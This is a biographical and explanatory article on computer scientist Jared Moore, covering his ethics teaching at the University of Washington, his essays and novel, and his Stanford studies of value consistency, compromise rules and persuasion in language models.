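# Jared Moore: career, research and fiction, from the University of Washington to Stanford

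## Degrees, jobs and teaching, from Washington to Stanford

Jared Moore is a computer scientist and novelist working towards a PhD at Stanford University. He studies large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Most of his research relates to alignment, getting an AI system to act on the intentions and values of the people it serves.

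In the Stanford profile *Jared Moore*, Moore asks, "How can we get AI to do what we want?" He wants to know whether language models can understand what people think and work out what is right, and how well they do so in settings such as therapy. He came to these questions after working on mobile banking software, at two research institutes and at a start-up, and after teaching ethics to programmers for several years.

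### A master's degree and a first seminar

Moore earned a master's degree in computer science at the University of Washington (UW) in Seattle. While there, he worked on digital financial services with Richard Anderson, a professor of computer science, according to the biography for a talk by Moore (2019). These services include payments, transfers and savings by mobile phone, often for people without access to a bank.

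The model for such services was M-Pesa in Kenya. When the University of Washington announced Anderson's research group, it gave the example of a Nairobi taxi driver who hands a local merchant $50 and his wife's phone number. She gets a text message and goes to a merchant near her village, who gives her $48 or keeps part of it for her as savings. This was fairly simple in Kenya because it had one dominant phone company, but the service had proved hard to copy in countries with several. The Gates Foundation gave the group $1.7 million over two years to work on technical problems such as security, identity checks and making software run across different phone networks.

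Anderson (2018), in *UW Digital Financial Services Research Group*, described what the group had built by the end of the grant. The main system was UW Pesa, a small working mobile money service that researchers could experiment on. It used USSD, the protocol behind the text menus that even the cheapest phones can open. USSD needs a phone network, so the group had to run a small one of its own, patching open-source software until a local base station could carry the menus. Users could then deposit and withdraw cash through an agent and send money to each other. Anderson planned to release the components and install the system at other universities, including a partner in Lahore.

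The group also audited financial apps already in use and found many vulnerabilities. It demonstrated attacks with ThinSIMs, overlays for a phone's SIM card that can intercept and alter traffic between the phone and the network. With the partners in Lahore, it worked on detecting fraudulent texts. Anderson's slides include one in Urdu saying that 25,200 rupees had arrived from a welfare scheme and giving a number to call. Other members interviewed women who ran small businesses and found, in preliminary results, that cash already worked pretty well for them. Moore names only the field and his supervisor on the project, so his part in this work is unclear.

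Moore's teaching is much better documented. In winter 2018 he ran a seminar called CSE 490E, whose syllabus is the University of Washington's *Ethics, Society, and Computers* (2018). The class met for fifty minutes on Tuesdays. Moore listed himself as "chief explorer" where an instructor's name would normally go, and wrote that the course was not meant to dictate what is ethical. Each week students read an article or paper and submitted a response of three to five sentences. Anyone who submitted seven responses out of ten and attended seven classes out of ten got credit.

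Most weeks paired a broad question with a case. For accountability, the class read about the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults gave patients massive overdoses, and discussed who is to blame when a program goes wrong. For algorithmic bias, it read ProPublica's investigation of software that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Another week covered the "normal" user designers tend to have in mind and the people this idea excludes. Moore often suggested ways for students to pursue a subject further, such as a research group on campus or the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. The reading for the last session was an essay titled *Are Ethicists an Obstacle to Progress?*, and one of the discussion questions was whether looking at technology through an ethical lens, as the course did, is worthwhile at all.

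### Research fellow, program manager, lecturer

By April 2019 Moore was a research fellow at the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit in Mumbai that applies AI to social problems. His biography from that month describes the job as building tools, writing policy and promoting ethics.

The biography was written for a lunchtime talk at UW on the state of ethics in computer science. In his abstract, Moore linked the sudden prominence of the word "ethics" to the field's own failures, such as Facebook's privacy scandals and Google's help with military drones. He later answered some of the audience's questions by email. Asked how to resolve disagreements about basic values, he replied that recognising they exist is a start. Someone else had asked whether technology that protects privacy also helps disinformation to spread. Moore said it might, but he worried that the argument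 was a red herring. He said it could discredit designing for privacy altogether, and that it assumed goodwill from whoever controls the means of communication.

His next jobs are harder to date. VentureBeat's undated author page *Jared Moore* describes him as both an ethics advisor and lecturer at UW and technical program manager at Xnor.ai, a Seattle start-up that made AI software for small, low-power devices. The page credits him with a paper for a conference held in January 2020, so the two jobs probably overlapped around then. He also worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. MINT Lab's *Jared Moore* and the Future of Life Institute's *Jared Moore* both list it among his employers, without a date or job title.

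The UW lectureship lasted longest. According to the course list on his homepage, Moore taught Computer Ethics from 2020 to 2023. During those years he also taught Introduction to Artificial Intelligence (2021 to 2022), in which students learned how to build AI systems, and The Philosophy of AI (2022 to 2023), a class he created.

Computer Ethics grew out of the 2018 seminar. According to the University of Washington's *Acknowledgments* for the course, Moore and Johan Michalove designed it, building on classes they had offered in the winters of 2018 and 2019. The new version started in winter 2020. At the university, Dan Grossman argued for it, and Ken Yasuhara, from the office that supports engineering teaching, gave feedback on it.

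By spring 2023, the weekly seminar had become a course that met twice a week and included a project, according to Moore's University of Washington syllabus, *Computer Ethics* (2023). In the first part, students began with history and data. They considered what counts as data, who collects it, and how systems of categories affect the people they sort. They then read critics of technology from several disciplines, and in the second part applied those critics' ideas to current products and disputes. Every class had required reading and a written assignment due at eight the night before, so that students arrived with something to say.

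The third class of the quarter illustrates the method. It covered Amazon Go, a shop with no checkouts, where cameras and sensors recorded what customers took. One article compared shopping there to shoplifting. In another, Ashlee Clark Thompson described her relief at shopping where nobody suspected her of stealing, but doubted that the shop would do anything about the prejudice behind such suspicion. Students had to say how the accounts differed, and whether the people at Amazon had considered each point of view or should have.

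A later class covered the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. Students judged a few crashes themselves and then read Hubert Etienne's attack on the whole exercise. In an optional paper, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques objects that an algorithm is a policy, because it applies the same choice in every car. A preference that looks harmless in one imagined crash may repeatedly put the same kind of person at a disadvantage once it becomes a rule. For the assignment, Moore asked students what one gains and loses by judging single cases compared with looking at the overall structure.

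Moore wanted the course to lead to more than discussion. Each class page had a section headed "Feeling motivated?", with examples of what other people had done about the day's subject. These included an open letter from Amazon employees pressing the company on climate change, and news of Google's decision to let a Pentagon contract lapse after its staff objected. One stated aim was for students to see themselves as both subjects and creators of the systems they studied. Moore explained the thinking behind this kind of teaching in a 2020 paper, one of several essays he wrote on the ethics of computing.

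The course continued after Moore left UW. Rachel Sobel, a graduate of the same school, taught it three times in 2024 and added readings and classroom activities. James Weichert taught it in spring 2026. His syllabus, the University of Washington's *Computer Ethics* (2026), keeps the two-part plan and repeats all eight of Moore's learning objectives word for word. It no longer covers facial recognition or speculative design, and now includes social media moderation and environmental impact. Amazon Go remains on the syllabus, with a new article on the closure of the shops, which Amazon announced in January 2026. Jaques's paper is now required reading, and Etienne's is now optional. Two of the readings, Megan Garber's history of the telephone area code and danah boyd's essay *Be Careful What You Code For*, were also used in the 2018 seminar.

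### Doctoral work at Stanford

In September 2023 Ergal Press published *The Strength of the Illusion*, Moore's satirical novel about a machine that writes. NewPages, in *New Book :: The Strength of the Illusion*, still introduced him as a UW lecturer. He went on to a PhD in computer science at Stanford, where his advisor is Nick Haber, an assistant professor in the Graduate School of Education. Diyi Yang, another Stanford computer scientist, co-wrote a 2024 paper with him on the values that language models express. Haber and Moore both belong to SPIRALS, a group that studies harmful conversations between people and chatbots, and its *People* page lists Moore as the contact.

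Moore received two fellowships in 2025. One was from Stanford University, whose *2025 SIGF Fellows* (2025) lists Moore as the Richard & Dixie Grossman Interdisciplinary Graduate Fellow. Stanford chose 36 fellows that year, in subjects from music to genetics, and only two were in computer science.

The other was the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety, named after a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, awards it. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship pays tuition and fees for five years of a PhD, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. Moore is one of two fellows in the class of 2025.

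The institute's money is for reducing the risk of existential catastrophe, which it defines as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for example by causing extinction. Work on lesser harms, such as unfair software for predicting who will reoffend, counts only if it belongs to a coherent plan for reducing that larger risk. Moore, who studies therapy chatbots, used the idea of values to connect his research to this goal in a statement for the institute titled *Jared Moore*. He named two dangers, possible "rogue agents" and the "everyday havoc" of systems that nobody understands, and argued that work on safety now would reduce both. Researchers first need a clearer account of what they mean by "values" and "alignment", he wrote, and then a way to identify which values a system should learn. At that point, he was measuring how closely language models match people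 on moral questions that people disagree about.

Fellows must now also agree to give half of their gross pay, including stock options and bonuses, to charity if they take a job at a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The promise covers jobs taken within two years of completing the fellowship, even jobs on a safety team. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies.

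It is uncertain whether this condition binds Moore. It appears in the terms for the round that closed in November 2025, too late for his class. *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, which mmfli posted to the Effective Altruism Forum to announce the round that closed in November 2023, describes the funding in some detail and mentions no such promise. The class of 2025 falls between the two rounds, and the institute does not say when it introduced the rule. It has since paused the programme, with no applications in autumn 2026, while it reconsiders the programme's direction.

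Moore is also a research affiliate of the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, led by the philosopher Seth Lazar. In spring 2025 he and David Gottlieb taught a new Stanford course, How to Make a Moral Agent. They taught it again a year later under both computer science and philosophy course numbers.

A moral agent is something that can tell right from wrong and answer for what it does. The course site, Stanford University's *How to make a moral agent* (2026), opens with questions such as whether it is bad to lie to ChatGPT and who is to blame when ChatGPT lies. The official description, Stanford University's *How to Make a Moral Agent*, considers whether reason makes humans moral agents or whether they have to feel one another's pain. The answer matters for machines because a system might reason well about ethics and feel nothing.

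According to Stanford University's *Course Project*, students may write a philosophy paper, a short technical paper like those AI workshops publish, or something more creative for their final project. Moore and Gottlieb posted three projects from the first year as examples. One student used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others, to see whether moral reasoning would emerge in a language model. Another proposed a framework for artificial moral patients, meaning artificial beings that can be wronged, whether or not they can do wrong.

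## Essays on computing ethics and a novel about a writing machine

Before Stanford, Moore mostly published arguments rather than experiments. Several deal with the duties of people who work in computing. In a 2022 paper, he discussed whether language models understand language, and he published his novel a year later.

### Tech workers and the word "good"

The earliest piece is Moore's article of 27 September 2018 for the technology news site TechCrunch, in which he argues that tech employees can make up for executives. He made a fuller case for the power of employees in a 2020 conference paper, *Towards a more representative politics in the ethics of computer science*.

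People usually expect a technology company's executives to answer for the harm it does, as when Congress questioned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg. Moore pointed out that Facebook had about two billion accounts and 45,000 employees, or roughly one employee for every fifty thousand users. He granted that these employees do not control the company, but they have some say in it. Zuckerberg first called the suggestion that fake news swayed the 2016 election "a pretty crazy idea," then changed his mind after pressure from his staff. An editor at Wired who investigated the episode concluded that engineers can put more pressure on executives than anyone else. This is better evidence of employees' influence than the ratio, which shows how many people a decision at Facebook affects but not who makes it.

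The main difficulty is that people can lose their jobs for speaking up, and some can take that risk more easily than others. By Moore's account, organisers of the 2018 Google walkout over sexual harassment faced retaliation and later left, and Google fired four union organisers in December 2019. He also imagined two graduates with the same politics and the same job offer from a cloud computing company with military contracts. One is the first in her family to go to college, and her parents were born abroad. The other has two parents with doctorates who paid his tuition, so he can turn the job down at less risk. Moore answered that people can act in other ways, such as asking about a company's positions during hiring or writing in public. These are safer, but executives can ignore them more easily.

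In *AI for Not Bad*, Moore (2019) objected to the phrase "AI for social good", which universities, companies and governments were applying to their projects. He listed his employer at the time, the Wadhwani Institute, among the laboratories using such language. He proposed calling the field "AI for not bad" instead.

He objected that people decide what counts as social good by subject. A project on health or poverty qualifies because of its field, regardless of what it does. For example, Palantir, a data company that builds crime prediction systems, had formed a partnership with the United Nations' World Food Programme. By the usual test this was social good, but a group concerned with the responsible use of data published an open letter against it. The test also leaves out work that may deserve the label, such as federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data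 in one place and could protect privacy.

Moore offered a stricter definition, based partly on the capability approach, a theory that measures well-being by what people have a real opportunity to do. On this definition, a good project gives people more of these opportunities, addresses the structural causes of oppression, and does at least as well as other uses of similar resources. He imagined a phone app that screens babies for birth defects, designed with a West African community that has little access to health care. The app might count as good if training medical staff with the same resources would not have achieved as much.

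Any such benefit has to outweigh the harms of AI. Training models uses a lot of energy, and many of the people who label the data work in exploitative conditions. Data collected for one purpose may also be used for another. In one case Moore cited, data meant to improve how resources were distributed to parolees was later used in a model that estimated who would reoffend. He thought every AI system involved some harm of this kind, so "not bad" was the more honest claim unless a project could show a net benefit.

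Of the four objections Moore considered, the hardest to answer is that "social good", though vague, marks a real difference. A researcher who models diseases has chosen differently from one who protects credit card companies from fraud. Moore replied that renaming the field would be better than ignoring the label's faults. But the new name, "not bad", does not help here, because it could describe the credit card work as well. His stricter definition separates the two better, though he admitted that it "remains vague".

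### Politics in the ethics classroom

The 2020 paper is mainly about teaching. Moore argued that ethics courses for computer scientists should cover political action, because a student who concludes that something is wrong still needs to know what to do about it. He gave the example of Amazon, which appeared to allow its facial recognition to be used on the US-Mexico border. An ethics class might ask whether the software identifies people of different races equally well. Moore thought this question was moot if the system contributed to treating asylum seekers as criminals, since equal accuracy would not make that just.

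He found that most teaching dealt with "microethics", the decisions an engineer makes about a product, and neglected the company and society around it. Accreditation requirements seemed to be moving the same way. ABET, which accredits many American engineering degrees, had expected computing students to understand "professional, ethical, legal, security and social issues". By the 2018–2019 cycle, its list of what students should learn referred to "legal and ethical principles" and had dropped the word "social", though programmes still had to cover the local and global impact of computing.

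Moore rejected the complaint that universities should stay out of politics, arguing that they cannot. He said that a department that teaches technical skills without discussing how companies use them is also taking a position, which he considered conservative.

Most of his suggestions were practical. Students could write public comments on a privacy bill then before the Washington State legislature, which could cover the government's use of facial recognition. He thought classes should ideally have fewer than 20 students, because these questions have no correct answer for a lecturer to pass on. He also wanted students to see what other tech workers had done, and he put this into practice in his own course. He hoped students might take actions ranging from talking to their families about technology to joining strikes.

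Of the eight objections Moore answered, the one that worried him most was that teaching politics might become another kind of whitewashing, in which instructors merely meet a requirement and students who have had their say in class do nothing outside it. He hoped that real examples and committed teachers would make this less likely, but he had no data to show it. He cited research that found ethics classes seem to have little effect on what engineers do. He said he was not claiming that education causes political action, and suggested studying which companies graduates of different departments go on to work for.

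None of the eight objections concerns which way the politics lean. The protests Moore described were mostly for left-wing causes, including campaigns against immigration enforcement and military contracts. A student who supports immigration enforcement or military contracts could fairly ask whether such a course would be "representative" of their views. Moore did leave some room for this student, since he wanted students to identify their own commitments. His example was someone who would rather let new technology go ahead than restrict it as a precaution.

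*The Price of Mechanization* (Moore, 2019), an essay for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, discussed Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, in which a central computer assigns people their jobs in an automated United States. Moore argued that the machines are less of a problem than the small group whose growing power they conceal. The rebels in the book fail because they only turn the hierarchy upside down. Moore thought the real United States had reached similar monopolies through trust in the free market instead of central planning.

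### Whether language models understand language

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey of people who work on language and computing, 51% of respondents thought language models can understand language. The figure was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe.

In *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022), Moore argued that part of the disagreement was over what "understand" means, and he distinguished three views. In one, which he called understanding-as-mapping, understanding language means connecting words with their meanings. Its supporters often imply that only humans have access to those meanings. Moore rejected this view because he did not think that meaning is separate from how people use words.

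In the understanding-as-reliability view, a system understands if it reliably gives sensible replies, whatever happens inside it. Even an enormous table with a suitable reply to every possible series of messages would understand.

Moore defended understanding-as-representation, the view that a listener understands when the words produce an internal representation similar enough to the one the speaker intended. On this view, someone who blurts out the right answer without thinking has not understood the question, and a thermostat represents the temperature, but not in the way a person does. Moore held that reliable behaviour is necessary for understanding and that the right representation is sufficient.

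People rarely need to check each other's representations. In Moore's example, Alisha writes to Bowen that she is unhappy, and he asks why. She can assume he understood because humans share many tendencies in how they learn and interpret the world. A chatbot may not share those tendencies, so it could pass the same tests as a person and still make mistakes that nobody expects. Moore therefore wanted researchers to examine how models work inside as well as what they produce.

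He also proposed tests that would compare those tendencies. People in Western countries tend to associate earlier events with the left and later ones with the right, and they respond faster when the possible answers follow that order. If a model shared this bias, it should give the correct answer a higher probability when the options run from earlier to later. Moore expected models with no notion of time to do poorly. More generally, he thought text leaves out much of what people use to work out meaning, such as how objects behave and what other people are attending to.

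Moore also considered whether bigger models would close the gap on their own. He accepted that, in theory, enough data and parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) could produce a system that nobody could tell from a human over text. But he doubted that anyone could afford it, because steady gains in performance had so far required exponential increases in size or data. He extrapolated that PaLM, a large Google model, would need about four trillion parameters and 100 times the computing to score perfectly on a range of English tasks, which would raise the cost from an estimated $10 million to $1 billion. He called these figures infeasible, and they did not include the cost of adding images and games.

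The amount of text used to train language models was another sign of their inefficiency. An average American child has heard between ten and fifty million words by the age of five, while the leading models had been trained on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as many. Some researchers concluded that the models must be learning the wrong thing. Moore was more cautious, because children also learn from what they see and do.

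AI companies have since spent the sums Moore thought infeasible, and their models are far more capable than those of 2022. That progress counts against his doubts about scaling, but it does not settle whether models understand in his sense. Better answers are evidence of reliability, though a system might produce them through representations quite unlike a person's.

The weak point in Moore's own view is that it is hard to check. He conceded that human representations are difficult to measure and may change with each attempt. He also accepted the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that AI researchers have relied too heavily on their own ideas of how a system should represent the world. He therefore did not say which representations a model must have, or how closely they must resemble a person's. Without such a standard, two researchers could examine the same model and still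 disagree about whether it understands. Moore was willing to say that models understood parts of language, though not in the way people understand each other.

### Two installations and a novel

Moore lists three creative works on his homepage. vuExposed (2017) was an installation on digital privacy at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. That autumn, the university's IT department helped a visiting student researcher set up an exhibit showing how vulnerable unencrypted web traffic is on an open wireless network, and this was probably vuExposed. Mother Mayfly (2018) was a mixed-media installation that produced short-lived poems.

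*The Strength of the Illusion* (2023), his first novel, is the latest of the three. Its narrator, Ty, is an AI researcher who has found out how to teach a machine to write. He joins Opel, a start-up that wants to sell literature on demand to millions of people and soon claims that its machine will automate human connection. According to the publisher's description on Bookwire, Ty and his girlfriend, an activist named Zora, are both running from their pasts and spend hours debating what sort of future to make. When Zora asks him to join her protest against big technology companies, he has to decide what he values. He turns to the writing machine for advice and loses himself in it.

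Much of the satire concerns the gap between Opel's ambitions and the people who work there. In a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews (2023), Ty says that he and a colleague "wanted the computer to produce God's work". The software reads everything the company connects it to. Its makers discuss queries and architecture in meetings, but Ty admits that they "never read any literature ourselves". He also comes to describe himself much as an engineer might describe a program. He reasons that his morals are patterns and his mind is a narrative, and he takes this almost as proof that he can do as he likes with himself.

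Moore describes the book as "about believing an AI that it is conscious". The publisher's summary is about what kind of relationships people want with machines and with each other, and does not mention consciousness. The two descriptions fit together, since what Ty believes about the machine affects how much its advice can mean to him. On his homepage, Moore keeps the novel separate from his papers and does not connect it with his later research on chatbots, some of which claim to be sentient.

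Kirkus Reviews called the novel "abstruse but often thought-provoking". Its reviewer described a relatively simple story told in a deliberately feverish style, with a lot of philosophy. The reviewer found some sentences "nearly incomprehensible", such as one in which Ty claws at his jaw and wriggles his legs to escape a needling pain, but thought the style mostly suited the characters and their "weird, off-kilter genius".

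## Studies of values and persuasion in language models

In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, Moore called for a clearer account of values and said he had begun by formalising the values and strategies that people use. For language models, the first question was whether they have values stable enough to measure.

### Whether a model's values hold steady

Several research groups had given language models opinion surveys and concluded that the models favour the values of people in places like Silicon Valley. Others had found that a model may change its answer when someone rewords the question, in which case a survey measures the wording as much as the model. In *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Moore said that calling a person biased implies that they act in much the same way in different circumstances. He said nobody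 had established this for language models.

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) measured value consistency, meaning how similar a model's answers stay when the question changes in ways that should not matter much. They reworded questions, translated them, asked related questions on the same topic, and asked for open-ended arguments instead of a multiple-choice answer.

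OpenAI's GPT-4 listed controversial topics, such as abortion and the status of Taiwan, and uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving and sushi, for the United States, China, Germany and Japan. It then generated yes-or-no questions about each topic. The dataset has about 760 different questions on 180 topics, with each question worded five ways. Counting translations separately, it covers 335 topics in four languages, with 8,005 questions including the rewordings.

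Human annotators judged 77% of GPT-4's controversial topics to be controversial, but also 46% of its supposedly uncontroversial ones. In languages other than English, they judged that 69% of its sets of reworded questions asked the same thing throughout, so some of the inconsistency in those languages may come from the questions.

The models included Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Cohere's Command R and the Chinese model Yi. The main results cover models with at least 34 billion parameters. For comparison, 165 people in the United States answered the controversial American questions in English. Of these, 84 answered related questions on a topic and 81 answered rewordings of a single question.

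Moore and his co-authors converted each answer into support for the topic or opposition to it, and recorded the probability the model gave to each. Suppose a model is certain that euthanasia is morally acceptable, but equally certain that it should not be legal. Its two answers are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the probability of support first, and the point midway between them is (0.5, 0.5). The score is the average distance of the answers from that central point, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. To compare (1, 0) with the centre, one takes the average of the two, (0.75, 0.25), and works out how far each lies from it:

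½ × ln(1/0.75) + ½ × [0.5 × ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.25)] ≈ 0.22

The second answer gives the same result by symmetry. However, the paper gives the score for a complete flip as about .46, which is the square root of 0.22. The *jensenshannon* function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, takes the square root and returns .4645 for this comparison. The paper's maximum for questions with three possible answers, .56, is also consistent with taking the square root. The published scores are therefore probably square roots, although the printed formula does not include one. A score of 0 means identical answers.

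The fine-tuned version of Llama 3, which Meta had trained further to behave as an assistant, scored about .4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights. The base model, trained only to predict text, scored about .2 on euthanasia and .1 on women's rights.

Part of this contrast comes from the questions. Three of the five on euthanasia ask whether it is acceptable, whether it should be legal and whether people have a right to decide how they die. The other two ask whether legal euthanasia could be misused or lead to involuntary euthanasia, so "yes" suggests opposition. Someone who said yes to all five would score roughly .45, though a person can consistently want euthanasia to be legal and worry about misuse. On women's rights, "yes" is the supportive answer to every question. A model that tends to say yes would therefore look inconsistent on euthanasia and perfectly consistent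 on women's rights. This can't be the whole explanation, because models were also very consistent on income inequality, where "yes" favors one side on some questions and the other side on the rest.

On related questions about controversial American topics, the fine-tuned Llama 3 had an average inconsistency score of .19, compared with .12 for the base model and .29 for people. The base model's scores varied less by topic, from .07 to .20, while the fine-tuned model's ranged from 0 to .45 and people's from 0 to .44. Most fine-tuned models were also less consistent than their base versions when the researchers reworded a question, but Llama 3 was an exception.

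These figures do not show that base models have firmer values, because a model that gave every answer a probability of 50% would score a perfect 0 without favouring any answer. People could only answer yes or no, while a model's probabilities could shift slightly, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this difference probably exaggerates human inconsistency.

Controversy affected consistency more clearly. The fine-tuned Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Models were generally somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice. All of them, even Yi, were most consistent in English on American topics.

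Overall, Moore and his co-authors found language models more consistent than earlier studies had. Paul Röttger and colleagues had found a few models fairly inconsistent between wordings and between question formats. Bangzhao Shu and colleagues had found that changes as small as an extra space could alter the results of a personality test, in models with no more than 13 billion parameters. Moore and his co-authors suggested that larger models may reduce the problem, though they did not test the effect of size. In the interview with Stanford HAI, Moore called the models "incredibly inconsistent on controversial topics" and said people should not ascribe values on such topics to them.

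Later studies have found inconsistencies that these four tests would miss. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) had models choose between two actions in everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose her health status. They inferred each model's ranking of values from its choices, then asked it for 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference and inferred a second ranking from those. The two rankings correlated only weakly. Fine-tuning modestly improved the match, whereas Moore's team had found base models more consistent than fine-tuned ones. The studies used different measures, and Nair and Wang's models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Base models with no clear preferences may also contribute to the difference, since they can score well on Moore's measure even though their rankings of values would be mostly noise.

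*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, a 2025 conference paper, looked at how a model's values relate to one another. Some values tend to go together in people, but models given ordinary prompts did not reproduce this pattern.

The newest of these studies, *VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models are self-consistent. Each model was told to write examples that followed or violated a principle, then judged them without knowing where they came from. GPT-5.1's judgements matched the writing instructions in more than 99% of cases, but those of one model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series matched in only 71%. The researchers examined 200 mismatches across the models and attributed 82% to examples that did not fit the instructions and only 15% to reversed judgements. Most of the mismatches therefore came from failures in writing the examples, and are weak evidence about whether the models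 apply their values consistently.

Moore does not think consistency is always desirable, and told Stanford HAI that people often want models to "represent a distribution of ideas". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which Taylor Sorensen led and Moore co-wrote, formalises situations in which a model should vary its answers to represent a population, such as when filling a simulated social media platform with believable users. This differs from changing an answer because of the wording, which gives each user a single view and no sign that there are others.

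### Adding benefits or multiplying them

If an AI system has to serve people with different values, someone must also decide how to combine those values. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compares two rules for doing this. The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's benefits and picks the option with the largest total. The Nash product multiplies the benefits instead, and the researchers treat it as a version of contractualism, the view that a fair arrangement is one everybody involved could agree to.

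Suppose one option gives two people benefits of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the higher sum, 10 to 8, but the lower product, 9 to 16. Multiplying benefits is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so doubling a small benefit counts as much as doubling a large one. When groups differ in size, each group's benefit is raised to the power of its share of the population before multiplying.

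Participants imagined advising their local health department on three proposals, each affecting three equal-sized groups, and had to pick the "best compromise". In one case, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another saved every group $51. The savings from the first proposal have a larger sum ($203 to $153), but those from the second have a much larger product (132,651 to 10,201). Other versions concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life.

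When the rules disagreed and people saw only numbers, 54% chose the proposal with the largest product, 17% chose the one with the largest sum, and the rest chose the third. When people saw charts, between 67% and 76% chose the largest product. One chart showed each proposal as a set of bars, so the proposal with the largest sum had the largest area. If anything, this should have helped the utilitarian rule, which picks the largest sum, but people still favoured the product.

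The main set of cases is weaker evidence for multiplication than these percentages suggest, because it used only the amounts 1, 51 and 101. With equal groups, the two rules then favour different options only when 51 for everyone competes with 1, 101 and 101, and people who simply like equal shares would also choose 51 for everyone. However, a second set with random amounts showed the same trend. When the product disagreed with a modified sum that penalises inequality, participants preferred the product, whatever weight the researchers gave the penalty. They also preferred it to maximising the benefit of the worst-off group, so a liking for equality alone does not explain all the results.

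GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. It was less predictable in what should have been the easy case, when both rules recommended the same proposal. In the main set, it chose that proposal more often than chance only when the prompt described how to multiply the benefits. It did better with random amounts. Smaller models were closer to guessing throughout. GPT-4's agreement with people in the difficult cases therefore does not prove that it weighs benefits as they do.

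The choice of rule seldom matters in existing datasets. Moore and colleagues found that the two rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars that Moore used in his teaching. They argued that even a small percentage of disagreements could affect many decisions once automated systems are widespread. Their participants were all American adults, and the study tested which compromises seem right to people, so it does not show whether those compromises are right.

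### A persuasion game

Serving people's values also requires theory of mind, psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe and want. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and children have to say where she will look for it. Language models can often answer such questions, but they might only be applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. As in Moore's 2022 paper on understanding, a correct answer doesn't show how the system reached it.

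In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested language models for planning theory of mind, the ability to use an idea of what someone believes and wants to choose actions that will change their mind. The team, which included Moore's advisor Nick Haber, built a game called MindGames in which a persuader has to win a target over to one of three proposals.

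In one round, the proposals would affect how safe AI is, how fast it develops and how much the public trusts it. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A but is not allowed to lie. The target starts out preferring C, dislikes fast development, likes public trust, and does not know everything the proposals would do. If the persuader reveals only that A slows development and C speeds it up, the target switches to A. If the persuader also reveals that B slows development and increases trust, the target switches to B and the persuader loses.

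The target was a bot that always chose the best proposal given what it knew. It answered questions about its knowledge and preferences honestly but never volunteered anything. In half the games, the persuader could see the bot's knowledge and preferences from the start, and in the rest the persuader had to ask about them.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts about the proposals, two are needed to win, two ruin the attempt and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

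(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then hitting both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5% when n is six. The researchers used a more generous 10% as the chance baseline.

The 124 human participants won 29% of games when the information was hidden and 22% when they could see it, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that works through a problem before answering, won 78% of games when the information was visible. When it was hidden, the model's win rate was 11 percentage points below that of people and not reliably above chance.

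The main reason was that o1-preview did not ask enough questions. It revealed 2.3 facts on average in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. When the prompt included an example of a successful game, o1-preview won 60% of hidden games. It won 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing, although each variant covered only 20 games.

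How far this result reflects theory of mind depends on whether theory of mind includes knowing to ask. Moore and colleagues argue that it does, because a persuader asks only if they realise that the target may know and want different things. But in the variants, o1-preview could often use the answers once the game pushed it to ask, so its failure to ask unprompted looks more like a failure to start the right plan than an inability to reason about the target.

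### Persuading people instead of a bot

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that language models can persuade people whose views they do not already know, although the 2025 results might suggest they would struggle to. The researchers tested a newer OpenAI model, o3, against the same bot and then against people. In the second experiment, human targets played a role with assigned preferences and earned a bonus for making choices that fit them. In the third, targets used their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

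| Target | Target's knowledge and preferences | Human persuaders won | o3 won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Bot | Visible | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Visible | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own preferences | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| Person with own preferences | Visible | 54% | 94% |

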